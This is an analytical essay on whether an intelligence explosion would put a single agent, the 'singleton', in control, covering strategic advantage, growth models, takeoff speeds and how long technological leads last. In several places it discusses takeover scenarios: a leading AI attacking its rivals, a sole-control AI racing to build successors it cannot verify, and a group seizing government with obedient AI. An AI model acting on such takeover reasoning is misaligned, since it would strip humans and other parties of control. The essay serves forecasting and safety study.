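# Would a technological transition put one agent in charge? The probability for humans and for alien species

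## What counts as a single dominant agent, and what would have to happen for one to arise

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy. It can also exert effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. The opposite is a multipolar outcome, in which several agents remain at the top and none can overrule the rest. A world of sovereign states is multipolar, and humanity has never had a singleton.

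Most of the interest in singletons comes from thinking about technological transitions, which are changes in technology that lastingly alter how fast an economy or its capabilities grow. Farming and industry were two such transitions. Machine intelligence may be another, and it could speed up its own development far more directly than they did. An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces the idea to I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine able to outdo people at every intellectual activity would also outdo them at designing machines, so it could design a better machine, which could design a better one still.

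In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) use "intelligence explosion" only for a loop strong enough to compress years of advances into months or less. They think current productivity gains fall short of that threshold but are probably approaching it. They report that at Anthropic, a leading AI company, the share of research and development work that AI completed under only high-level human supervision rose from 1% to 26% between March and August 2026.

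Whether a technological transition would put one agent in charge, and whether the answer would be the same for any technological species, depends a good deal on what counts as one agent.

### One agency, many possible forms

Bostrom's concept of a singleton is much broader than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a world dictatorship or a superintelligent machine so powerful that nobody could thwart its plans. Even a moral code could produce one. Suppose followers of the code must favour one another. Once enough agents accept it and can check one another's compliance, joining benefits even those who don't believe in it, so the code may spread to everyone. If it is also prescriptive enough to coordinate action across the whole world, Bostrom counts the result as a singleton. He also counts a world in which all sufficiently advanced cultures converge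 on the same values.

The convergence case fits the definition only loosely, because agents with identical goals can still disagree about the facts, and shared values don't by themselves give anyone the power to stop a defector. Bostrom's earlier paper *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004) requires the moral code to include provisions for its own stability and enforcement, which seems the better test. It also adds a stable alliance of leading powers to the list.

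A singleton could contain an enormous variety of agents who pursue their own ends, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants might choose its goals through elections. A machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions, such as basic security, and otherwise go almost unnoticed in daily life. Every form of singleton can solve global coordination problems.

So we should count independent centres of decision rather than minds or machines. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in their draft on the polarity problem, call an outcome multipolar whenever several superintelligences shape the future, even if they cooperate. A dozen superintelligences in a permanent, binding alliance would be multipolar by their definition but a singleton by Bostrom's. It is also possible to mistake many copies of one AI system for a single agent. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, points out that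 such copies could together outproduce the rest of humanity without forming a strategic unit, because different owners might control different copies.

Whether an agent is a singleton also depends on what lies within its reach. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies or alien civilizations existed within reach of Earth, since it would then have peers. Many singletons could exist in the universe at once if they were too far apart to affect one another. We can therefore ask whether each alien species brings its own domain under one agent without asking who rules the galaxy. Because new peers could come within reach, a singleton may also have to plan for losing its position. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that an AI in sole control of Earth might still fear extraterrestrial competition,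 and might hurry to build stronger successors whose goals it could not fully verify.

The question matters partly because a single dominant agent could end arms races and prevent a scramble to colonize space. Bostrom argues that in evolutionary competition, agents who sacrifice everything to growth gradually displace those who keep leisure, art or perhaps consciousness. He thinks only a singleton could restrain this competition, because any local power that protected such things would fall behind rivals that did not. Assadi argues in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* that strong multilateral coordination or a strong advantage for defenders could in principle also stop competitive pressure. Coordination that strong comes close to being a singleton on Bostrom's definition, though a world of well-defended independent powers does not. The danger of a singleton is that a bad one would harm the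 whole civilization, with no competitors to weaken it, nowhere for its people to emigrate, and no better neighbours to offer a model for reform. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively prefer multipolar outcomes for a related reason. If only some superintelligences share human values, a single winner might not be one of them, whereas among many superintelligences humanity would have at least a few advocates.

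### Having an advantage, using it and keeping control

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for the position from which a leader could create a singleton by itself. Grace reports that he defined it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination.

Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, coined "major strategic advantage" for a lower threshold than world domination, namely advantages sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society. A party might have such an advantage without being able to rule the world. According to the EA Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today, and domination may require safety from future attacks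 as well as existing ones.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious obstacle at present. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) uses the narrower phrase "decisive military advantage" for what a state with superintelligence might hold over states without it. The paper counts the advantage as decisive only if the leader can undermine a nuclear power's ability to threaten credible retaliation, so a leader can be far ahead in technology and still lack a decisive advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) uses a related term, a "strategic monopoly" on power, which would leave rivals subject to one state's will.

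An agent can have such an advantage and not use it. The usual example is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, recounted in Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an adaptation of Bostrom's chapter. The mathematician John von Neumann and, at times, the philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured a preventive nuclear war against the Soviet Union, but the United States never launched one. In 1946 it instead proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have placed nuclear weapons under an international agency. Stalin saw that the American side could outvote him, and the plan collapsed.

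It isn't clear that the American nuclear monopoly was decisive, which weakens the example. In the discussion under Grace's summary, one reader objected that the Soviet Union had just survived losing a large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would not have crippled it. Still, the Americans held a large advantage over their main rival for four years and did not gain control of the world.

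Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, would include willingness to act in the definition. He argues that an option hardly counts as an advantage if its holder would never take it, and that holders differ. A pathogen that killed nearly everyone, for example, might suit a terrorist group but would be no use to a democracy. He is right about that, but for estimating probabilities it seems better to separate ability from willingness, because the evidence for each is different. A leader's ability depends on weapons, defences and the speed of research, while its willingness depends on its aims, its fear of failure and its internal politics. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* also separates them, and allows that a human project with a well-aligned AI might refrain from taking over the world even if it could. Bostrom expects a machine to hesitate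 less than a government would, partly because it need not worry about factions splitting off.

An agent that gained control would also have to keep it. Bostrom held that a singleton could be assured of stability only if it had no external competitors and regulated its domestic affairs so that no internal challenge to its constitution could arise. Defeating every rival would meet the first condition, but heirs, generals, or successor systems with goals of their own could still challenge the singleton from within.

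### The singleton hypothesis

Bostrom's singleton hypothesis is that Earth-originating intelligent life will eventually form a singleton. He called this an open question but thought it "more likely true than not".

Several of Bostrom's reasons describe a gradual move towards unity. Human political units have grown from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and international bodies, and he extrapolates this trend to a singleton. Support for unification could also grow as problems that only a singleton can solve become more pressing. A catastrophe might speed this up, just as the two world wars led to the League of Nations and then the United Nations.

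He also describes an abrupt route, in which an agency with a decisive lead in artificial intelligence or molecular nanotechnology could use its superiority to stop others from catching up. Better surveillance, reliable lie detection and faster communication might help a singleton form, and then make it permanent by letting it suppress internal challenges. But he says cryptography may make strong central control harder, and people who think the drawbacks outweigh the benefits may resist.

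None of this yields a probability. A trend towards fewer and larger units can stall at a handful, and neither the League nor the United Nations came close to having the two powers in the definition. The best support for the hypothesis is probably that unification only has to happen "eventually" and could then be permanent. If a civilization can enter a unified state but never leave it, the chances of entering accumulate, and something unlikely in any one century may become likely over a million years. Sebastian Hagen, another reader in Grace's discussion, argued along these lines that a single AI could become dominant later if it did not do so at the start, and he doubted that any other arrangement would be as stable over such long periods. But the argument fails if the chance of unification shrinks quickly enough, as it might once colonies spread out of one another's reach, or if some multipolar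 arrangement can be just as permanent.

The hypothesis also doesn't specify when a singleton would arise. One that formed through ten thousand years of slow mergers would confirm it, but would provide little evidence about whether an intelligence explosion puts one agent in charge.

### A chain of four steps

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein offer one way to break the narrower question into parts. In their simplest model, the first powerful AI attacks every potential rival as soon as it can, while the second prepares a defence. The first wins if its attack takes less time than the second's lag behind it plus the time the second needs for its defence. The time an AI takes to become powerful does not affect the result, because the model assumes it is the same for both.

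This isolates the contest between a leader and a follower, but it leaves out two things that matter for a singleton. The rivals cannot unite by agreement. And an "attack" is by definition something that disempowers its victim permanently, so the question whether control lasts never comes up. A fuller chain has four steps. A lead becomes large (L). The leader converts it into control (C). Failing that, the parties unite by other means (A). Control, however it came about, holds (H). Given that the civilization survives the transition, the probability of a lasting singleton is

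P = [P(L)P(C|L) + (1 − P(L)P(C|L))P(A)]P(H)

where

- P(L) is the probability that one party gets far enough ahead, and stays ahead for long enough before rivals copy it, for control over all the others to become a serious possibility;
- P(C|L) is the probability that the leader turns such a lead into control, given that it has one (the vertical bar means "given");
- P(A) is the probability that the parties unite in some other way, for instance by treaty, merger or a convergence of values, given that no leader has taken control;
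- P(H) is the probability that unified control lasts, given that it has come about.

P(L)P(C|L) is the chance that a leader takes over. One minus that product is the chance that no takeover happens, either because nobody got far ahead or because the leader could not or would not use its lead. Multiplying this remainder by P(A) gives the chance of unification by the other route. The bracket adds the two routes, and multiplying by P(H) removes the cases in which unity later breaks down. "Survives" means that some intelligent agent still exists after the transition, so a world whose machines have displaced their makers still counts.

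The same formula can be written as P = [1 − (1 − P(L)P(C|L))(1 − P(A))]P(H), which shows that a singleton fails to form only if both routes fail. P can never exceed P(H), however large one agent's lead. Who gets ahead matters less as unification by agreement becomes more likely, so someone who thinks P(A) is close to 1 can ignore most of the argument about leads.

That argument is mainly about P(L). Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the capability gap between a leading AI system and a rival a few months behind, making a winner-take-all dynamic more likely. Chan and colleagues worry that a state could turn a modest lead in military research into a decisive one, though they add that the spread of technology to others could help preserve checks on power. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, observes that new technologies typically spread before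 a small group can use them to dominate. Anyone who expects AI to give a decisive advantage therefore has to explain why it is an unusual technology.

P(C|L) depends on whether the large lead amounts to a decisive strategic advantage, given the possibility of nuclear retaliation, and on whether the agent holding that advantage uses it.

The formula simplifies in ways that could matter. It uses the same P(H) for both routes, although an empire won by force may well last for a different length of time than a union its members chose. P(A) depends on how much time is allowed. It also averages over very different situations, including those in which a leader that declines to conquer may be in a strong position to propose a treaty.

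The formula also applies to alien species, but each would have its own value for each term. Even one different value could make a species' prospects differ from ours. For example, a species whose members merge their interests easily would have a higher P(A), even if its technology spread among rivals as ours does.

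## How accelerating growth widens a head start

The first step in the chain above is a large lead, which has probability P(L). A lead can become more valuable even if its length in months stays the same, because progress per month can grow.

Suppose two parties grow at the same steady exponential rate, doubling in size every d months, and the follower trails the leader by T months. The follower needs T months, or T/d doublings, to reach the leader's present size. The leader is therefore ahead by a factor of

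2^(T/d)

A six-month lead makes the leader about 3 times as large as its rival if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 64 times as large if it is one month. But this ratio stays constant as long as the doubling time does, so under steady exponential growth, a leader that starts out three times as large as its rival is still three times as large a century later.

Growth can also accelerate. In hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises in proportion to size, so a party twice as large as another also grows twice as fast in percentage terms. Its size at time t is

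Y = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

where

- Y0 is its size at the start;
- k is a constant that sets how strongly size feeds back into growth.

If a leader has size 2 and a follower has size 1, with k = 0.05, the leader initially grows at 10% per unit of time and the follower at 5%.

| Time | Leader's size | Follower's size | Ratio | Leader's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 75% |
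| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 11 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 101 | 99% |

At time 10 the follower reaches size 2, where the leader began. It has stayed 10 units of time behind throughout, but the leader has grown far more over those 10 units. The formula gives the leader an infinite size at time 10. No real economy can be infinite, so hyperbolic growth can at best describe the period before some limit slows the leader down. After that, the follower could start to catch up.

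Weaker feedback has the same effect, but less dramatically. The larger of two otherwise identical parties increases its relative lead whenever growth rates rise with size, and loses some of it whenever they fall with size. All of this assumes that the parties grow separately, without trading with or learning from each other.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

Tom Davidson applies this reasoning to national economies in *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. In recent history, countries have doubled their output roughly every 30 years. If two economies keep doubling at that rate, one that starts eight times as large as the other stays eight times as large.

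At present a rich country can't simply turn its output into a larger workforce. Davidson expects this to change with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which in his scenario automates both mental and physical work. A country could then spend its output on more AI systems and robots, whose labour would produce more output to spend on still more of them. Larger economies would then grow faster, and the largest would eventually produce more than 99% of world output. This would be an unusual route to a decisive strategic advantage because the leader would not have to attack anyone or break international norms.

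The argument depends on growth becoming so fast that output doubles every couple of years. Davidson thinks advanced technology could eventually allow output to double within weeks, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth significantly. If they are right, the leader's share might hardly change.

Trade is a problem for the argument because countries that trade with one another pool their resources, so a trading bloc grows like one large economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. If every country gained the technology at once and the United States cut itself off, the countries producing the other three quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Davidson accepts this and concludes that a country must pass 50% of world output before it can outgrow everyone else.

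He thinks a lead in AI could take the United States past that point. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and he calculates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. The eightfold rise has to apply to the ratio of American output to everyone else's, because eight times a quarter would be twice the world's output. That ratio is now 1 to 3, so it would become 8 to 3, which is a 73% share. A single historical case is weak evidence for such a large rise, but the threshold itself doesn't look out of reach.

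The United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output, so together they might outgrow everyone else without any such rise. But a bloc with many governments isn't yet one agent, and it might not hold together. Davidson imagines 100 people with equal shares of output. Any 51 of them could form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, but then 26 of the 51 could do the same to the remaining 25, and so on. People who foresaw this might not want anyone to start. He replies that a shared ideology might keep a bloc united, that AI might help its members make binding commitments, and that a national government could stop part of its own economy from breaking away. The last point seems right, and it makes a single country a better candidate than a bloc to become a singleton this way.

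Even a country with most of the world's output may depend on others for essential goods. The simple growth formula treats output as a single quantity, but a growing economy needs many different goods, and no country can make advanced chips alone. Davidson gives the example of ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-printing machines. Without those machines, the United States would have to rediscover ASML's methods before it could make more chips.

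He replies that the leader could withstand the loss. If a sudden end to trade cut everyone's output to a third, a country that had produced more than half of the total would still produce more than half. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms, or withdraw gradually so that its output never fell. And if economies were doubling every year, or even every week, it would soon recover the lost output.

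This works only if the break hurts both sides about equally. Suppose a country with 60% of world output cuts its production to a third by leaving, while production elsewhere falls only to a half. Each side then produces 20% of the former total, and the leader's majority is gone. The rest of the world might well lose less if it had the chip-printing machines and most of the factories, or more if it had come to depend on the leader's AI. Davidson's reply therefore shows that a majority economy could go it alone in some circumstances, depending on who controls which parts of the supply chain.

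A single company could in principle outgrow the world too. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital, such as factories and machines, at about $400 trillion. If a company with a monopoly on the best AI acquired $1 trillion of this capital and doubled it every month, it would have $512 trillion after nine months. Davidson would bet against such rapid doubling immediately after AGI, when he expects capital to double in about a year. He later judged monthly doubling more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software came first.

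Davidson is most uncertain about whether rivals would copy the leader's technology. He tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading.

### Fast, moderate and slow takeoffs

The value of a head start also depends on takeoff speed, the time from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described fast takeoffs as lasting minutes, hours or days, moderate ones months or years, and slow ones decades or centuries. A singleton is more likely if the takeoff is shorter than the gap between the leading projects. In a fast takeoff, the first project would almost certainly finish before the second began. In a slow one, many projects would go through the transition at the same time. A moderate takeoff could go either way, because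 the gap between projects might also be several months.

Bostrom modelled a system's rate of improvement as "optimization power" (the skilled effort that goes into improving it) divided by "recalcitrance" (the difficulty of improving it). An AI that works on its own design adds to that effort. If its contribution grows faster than the difficulty does, progress accelerates.

People who expect rapid change disagree about whether it would happen inside one project. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early AI safety researcher, and the economist Robin Hanson debated this in 2008. Yudkowsky thought that a single project's AI could begin improving itself and quickly become more capable than the rest of the world. He based this partly on human evolution. Human brains are built on much the same plan as chimpanzee brains, but only humans have science and cities, so fairly modest changes in design can bring an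 enormous jump in ability. An AI could also redesign itself, which brains did not do as they evolved.

Hanson thought that ability comes mostly from a huge stock of separate tools, skills and facts, which many firms develop and sell to one another, so a small project would have to either outdo all of them without their help or trade with them and share its gains. He also observed that many people had shared in the faster growth that farming and industry brought. He expected change to be fast, and thought that the world economy might come to double every month or so. He disagreed with Yudkowsky mainly about how many parties would take part in that growth.

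Christiano reached a similar view by a different argument. He reasoned that before anyone builds an AI that can transform research, someone will probably build one that does the job slightly worse. That weaker system will already be valuable, so investors will invest heavily in the field and many groups will use the system to speed up their work. In 2018 he proposed counting a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. By this definition, even a slow takeoff would involve faster growth than the world economy has ever had. Yudkowsky answered that smooth changes can have sudden results. A pile of uranium does little until each fission triggers, on average, slightly more than one other, and then the reaction grows exponentially.

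So far AI has developed more as Hanson and Christiano expected, with heavy investment and several leading companies close together. But human researchers have directed most of that progress, and Yudkowsky's claim is about what happens when AI can make progress without them. Broad, continuous growth also doesn't rule out a decisive lead. If progress everywhere ran at 100 times its usual speed, six months would bring 50 years of ordinary progress, and a rival six months behind might be like a 1940 army facing a 1990 one.

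### Is AI research already accelerating?

The best direct evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data. According to the blogger Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research. The published measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so outsiders can't check how well METR ruled out other causes.

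Another possible cause is a change in training methods. In a later comment on the METR assessment, posted in the running thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist (2024) points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI also roughly doubled in speed in 2024. That was when OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which it trained by large-scale reinforcement learning to work through problems before answering. AI agents were not yet good enough to explain that acceleration. Anthropic's progress sped up only in late 2025, so it may have gained the same one-off benefit about a year later. If so, Anthropic was catching up with a rival's technique, and its faster progress would be weak evidence about whether a leader can keep pulling further ahead of everyone else.

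A one-off change in training would explain the public scores well. But METR saw more than the public scores. It allowed that several causes may have started the acceleration, but claims that AI is now the main reason the faster pace has continued. If the pace holds or rises further during 2027, a one-off change in training will become a less convincing explanation.

OpenAI's figures on pretraining loss show an even sharper break. Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training, so lower is better. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) examines a logarithmic version of this measure for 13 OpenAI models, using a fixed sample from the company's own code. This log measure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, then 7.1 times as fast after February 2026, at about 0.156 a year.

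That break could also have a more ordinary cause. The commenter gw (2026) suggests in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed its problems and applied two years' worth of human research at once. If so, the steep fall would end once OpenAI had used up the backlog.

Loss also leaves out much of what makes a model useful. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve scientific problems and write code. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. According to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish news site Techkoll, METR found no matching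 break in two broader indices of capability. METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs. The sevenfold change is real, but it does not show that OpenAI's models are improving seven times as fast.

METR also measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models had reached up to 27 hours. At that rate, a developer six months ahead would have models that could handle tasks about three times as long as its rival's. The trend seems fairly solid. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent reanalysis, found that the doubling time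 changed by less than 10% under every variation. However, a systematic error in the estimates of human working time could put the horizons themselves off by a factor of 2.3.

### Why a ratio of scores is not a ratio of power

A time horizon three times as long doesn't make a developer three times as powerful, or even represent a fixed amount of technical progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take them 30. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Capability indices have a similar problem. The o3 score of 149 is 17% higher than GPT-4o's 127, but this doesn't mean that o3 can do 17% more of anything in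 particular.

Benchmarks may also exaggerate what models can do in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons inferred from benchmark scores with data on real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam also found that OpenAI's real-world horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied.

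Part of the gap may come from the choice of tasks. Benchmarks favour work that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on the same kind of work. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found clear acceleration on several measures after reasoning models arrived, but cautioned that progress might not have sped up as much on tasks without easily checked answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Choosing a research direction and running a country or a war also require judgment that is hard to check.

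A small difference in scores can still decide a contest when only the leader's models can break into a rival's networks. But a much wider margin may change little if both sides' models can break in, or if the outcome depends on factories and soldiers. To estimate P(L), we would need to know how capability translates into power in each important kind of contest, and no benchmark measures that.

### Compute and experiments as bottlenecks

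AI capability growth could accelerate long before economic growth does. Forethought's *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves its own algorithms without new chips or data centres. This would be faster and harder to govern than an explosion that required new factories. It is also the most plausible way for a lead of a few months to become very large.

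The main doubt is whether software can improve that fast with a fixed supply of computing power (compute). In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), METR researcher Ajeya Cotra estimates how much AI must be helping Anthropic's researchers if it has doubled the overall pace of progress. She treats capability as the product of training compute and algorithmic efficiency. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms must improve about 2 to 3 times as fast as before to double the overall pace.

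Researchers need compute to test their ideas too. Cotra's simple model gives labour and experiment compute equal weight:

rate of discovery ∝ √(research labour × experiment compute)

If compute stays the same, doubling the rate of discovery takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner, so the help from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. Allowing for this, Cotra estimates that the present gain in labour is about 10 times, close to the 12 times that Anthropic staff informally reported, though she stresses that the true figure could be substantially higher or lower. Her estimate implies that a tenfold gain in research labour has only doubled the pace of progress.

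An intelligence explosion would require improvements in AI to keep speeding up. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback loop into three links: better AI supplies more research labour, the extra labour increases total research effort, and the extra effort produces better AI. He concludes from METR's findings that the first link is much stronger than he had thought, and he revises his view of the other two only slightly.

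Compute matters most at the middle link. Anthropic's progress doubled in speed although its training compute grew no faster, which counts against the extreme view that extra labour is almost useless without extra compute. But Davidson still finds it plausible that a shortage of compute would cap progress at several times today's pace. Some algorithms help only in very large systems, as the transformer (the design behind modern language models) did. Automated researchers who could run only small experiments might miss such algorithms. METR saw no sign of a significant bottleneck over the next 12 months, but it was not confident of this, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several specific bottlenecks.

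Forecasts differ accordingly. Cotra says a naive extrapolation, in which each gain in speed feeds the next, leads to superintelligence within a year. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, expects AI to become superhuman at the engineering behind AI research, which would make experiments far easier but would not make the models dramatically different in nature. Davidson thinks the evidence favours accelerating progress but that it "could still go either way". His view seems the most reasonable, since a single doubling in speed could be the start of an explosion or a one-time gain.

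Compute also affects who would lead. In Cotra's model, a rival with four times the experiment compute can match a leader with four times the research labour. The more compute limits progress, the less a software lead helps, and the more likely it is that whoever owns the most chips will lead.

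## How long a technological lead lasts before rivals copy it

Faster growth widens the gap between a leader and its rivals, but rivals can close it by copying. A follower's lag is the time it needs to reach the leader's present position, either by inventing the technology itself or by copying it, whichever is faster. If a rival would need three years to invent a technology but could copy it in six months, the leader is only six months ahead. A six-month lead matters only if the takeoff is short compared with six months.

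### Lags in earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked for typical lags in six races that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important.

| Technology | Leader and date | Lag of the runner-up |
|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | 36 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | 4 months |
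| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | 4 months |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | 60 months |

Three of the six lags were four months or less, and the other three were between three and five years. Spying and published information often helped the follower. Bostrom adds that merely showing something can be done encourages others to try it.

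These races were all between two superpowers spending heavily to match each other, so they probably understate how long rivals would lag if they were poorer or slower to react. China, for example, tested its first fission bomb 19 years after the United States.

All six technologies also required a lot of equipment. Bostrom thought mathematical inventions might be a closer match for AI because they need little equipment. By the early 1970s, cryptographers at a British intelligence agency knew the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. They kept the ideas secret, but academics rediscovered them in 1976 and 1978, so the agency's lead lasted only a few years.

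Lags of one month to five years are longer than a fast takeoff and shorter than a slow one, so the outcome is hardest to predict in a moderate takeoff. Bostrom imagines a project that needs a year to get from human-level AI to strong superintelligence, with a rival six months behind. Although their takeoffs overlap, the leader could still gain a decisive lead if progress is slow for the first nine months, until the AI does most of the work of improving itself, and quick for the last three. The leader would finish in month 12, three months before the follower reached the quick stage, and would have at least that long to disable its rival.

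Copying may also become harder as the gap grows, because a follower that is far behind may lack the tools and knowledge to use the leader's latest advances, even if it can see them. Bostrom also points out that an AI system working on its own improvement has no disgruntled employees for a rival to hire or bribe.

### Hoarding ideas in a soft takeoff

In a 2019 essay for AI Impacts, the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo argued that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even in a "soft" takeoff, in which many projects advance together. He argued this while accepting Christiano's prediction that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

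He first argued from military history that, several times in the past 300 years, the strongest country could have conquered the whole world as it had been 30 years earlier. For example, the Germany of 1939 would probably have beaten the world's combined forces of 1910. If technology advances 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of 0.3 to 3 years should be worth as much as a 30-year lead was then.

Kokotajlo used a simple model to answer the objection that a project could get so far ahead only by innovating faster than the rest of the world combined. In the model, each project can use all public discoveries plus its own private ones. The project with the most private discoveries is ahead of every other project, even if the others together discover far more, because they can't use one another's secrets.

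The argument therefore depends on how well a project can keep its secrets. Kokotajlo expected leaks and spying to speed up much less than research, because they would still depend on people and institutions working at human speed. The Soviet Union had spies inside the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build a bomb. He also thought investors could support a company for years while it kept its best technology off the market, as Google's parent company had supported the AI company DeepMind through its losses. Britain failed to stop its early industrial technology from leaving the country, but secrets leak far more easily from a whole economy than from one AI project. Kokotajlo put the chance that a soft takeoff would give one project a decisive advantage at 30% or more.

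His scenario doesn't quite meet his own standard. Leaks, spying and sales cut a one-year lead to six months, which he equates with 15 to 150 years of the Industrial Revolution. But if progress were 10 to 100 times as fast as it was then, six months would equal only 5 to 50 years. Progress would have to be at least 60 times as fast for the lead to equal 30 years.

Kokotajlo later found a more serious mistake, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He had confused a lead measured in time with a lead measured in ideas. Roughly,

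lead in years = ideas the follower lacks / ideas the follower gains per year

Suppose the leader has 300 ideas that its rival lacks, and the rival gains 100 a year, so the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times faster everywhere, the rival gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300 ideas are a lead of less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 3,000 ideas the rival lacks, which would have been a 30-year lead at the old pace. Keeping a three-year lead through the speed-up is therefore about as hard as extending it to 30 years would have been before.

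The more the projects share, the faster the lead shrinks. Kokotajlo compares two projects that share nothing to identical cars that join a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart. If 90% of the leader's new ideas come from public research, it is as if a strong wind pushed both cars equally. The distance grows slightly, but the gap in seconds shrinks a great deal.

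Kokotajlo concluded that his original argument was wrong, though he still thought a decisive lead was possible. He thought a single company would probably gain one if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. According to Kokotajlo, Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead and win a war easily, but doubted that something as small as a company could. Kokotajlo replied that small groups often gain control of large ones, so a company might take over its own government without fighting it.

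The 30% figure is a guess, but the correction seems right. It means that acceleration preserves a lead only if the leader makes a large share of the world's progress and keeps it private.

### Would the leader's technology spread anyway?

Davidson thinks a leader would find it very difficult to stop rivals from copying its technology. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, he points out that Japan and China grew faster than the United States for much of the 20th century because they could adopt existing technologies. He also thinks that OpenAI made its first reasoning model, o1, much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how performance improved when the model used more computing power to answer. Rivals can also take apart any chip or robot that a company sells.

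His main argument is that an AI company with an enormous supply of cheap mental labour would earn the most by combining it with workers, factories and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. German workers might use instructions from American AI to build advanced robots with their existing machines. The robots would then be in Germany, where they could build the next generation. If several American companies had similar AI, they would compete for these deals, and the German firms might keep most of the profit. The American government could ban such sales, but that would mean giving up a great deal of income and perhaps losing customers to Chinese companies.

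Davidson can imagine a small group making the coordinated effort needed to stop this, after using obedient AI systems to seize control of the government and the economy. He thinks it more likely that the United States and its allies would extend their existing controls on AI chips in order to outgrow authoritarian countries.

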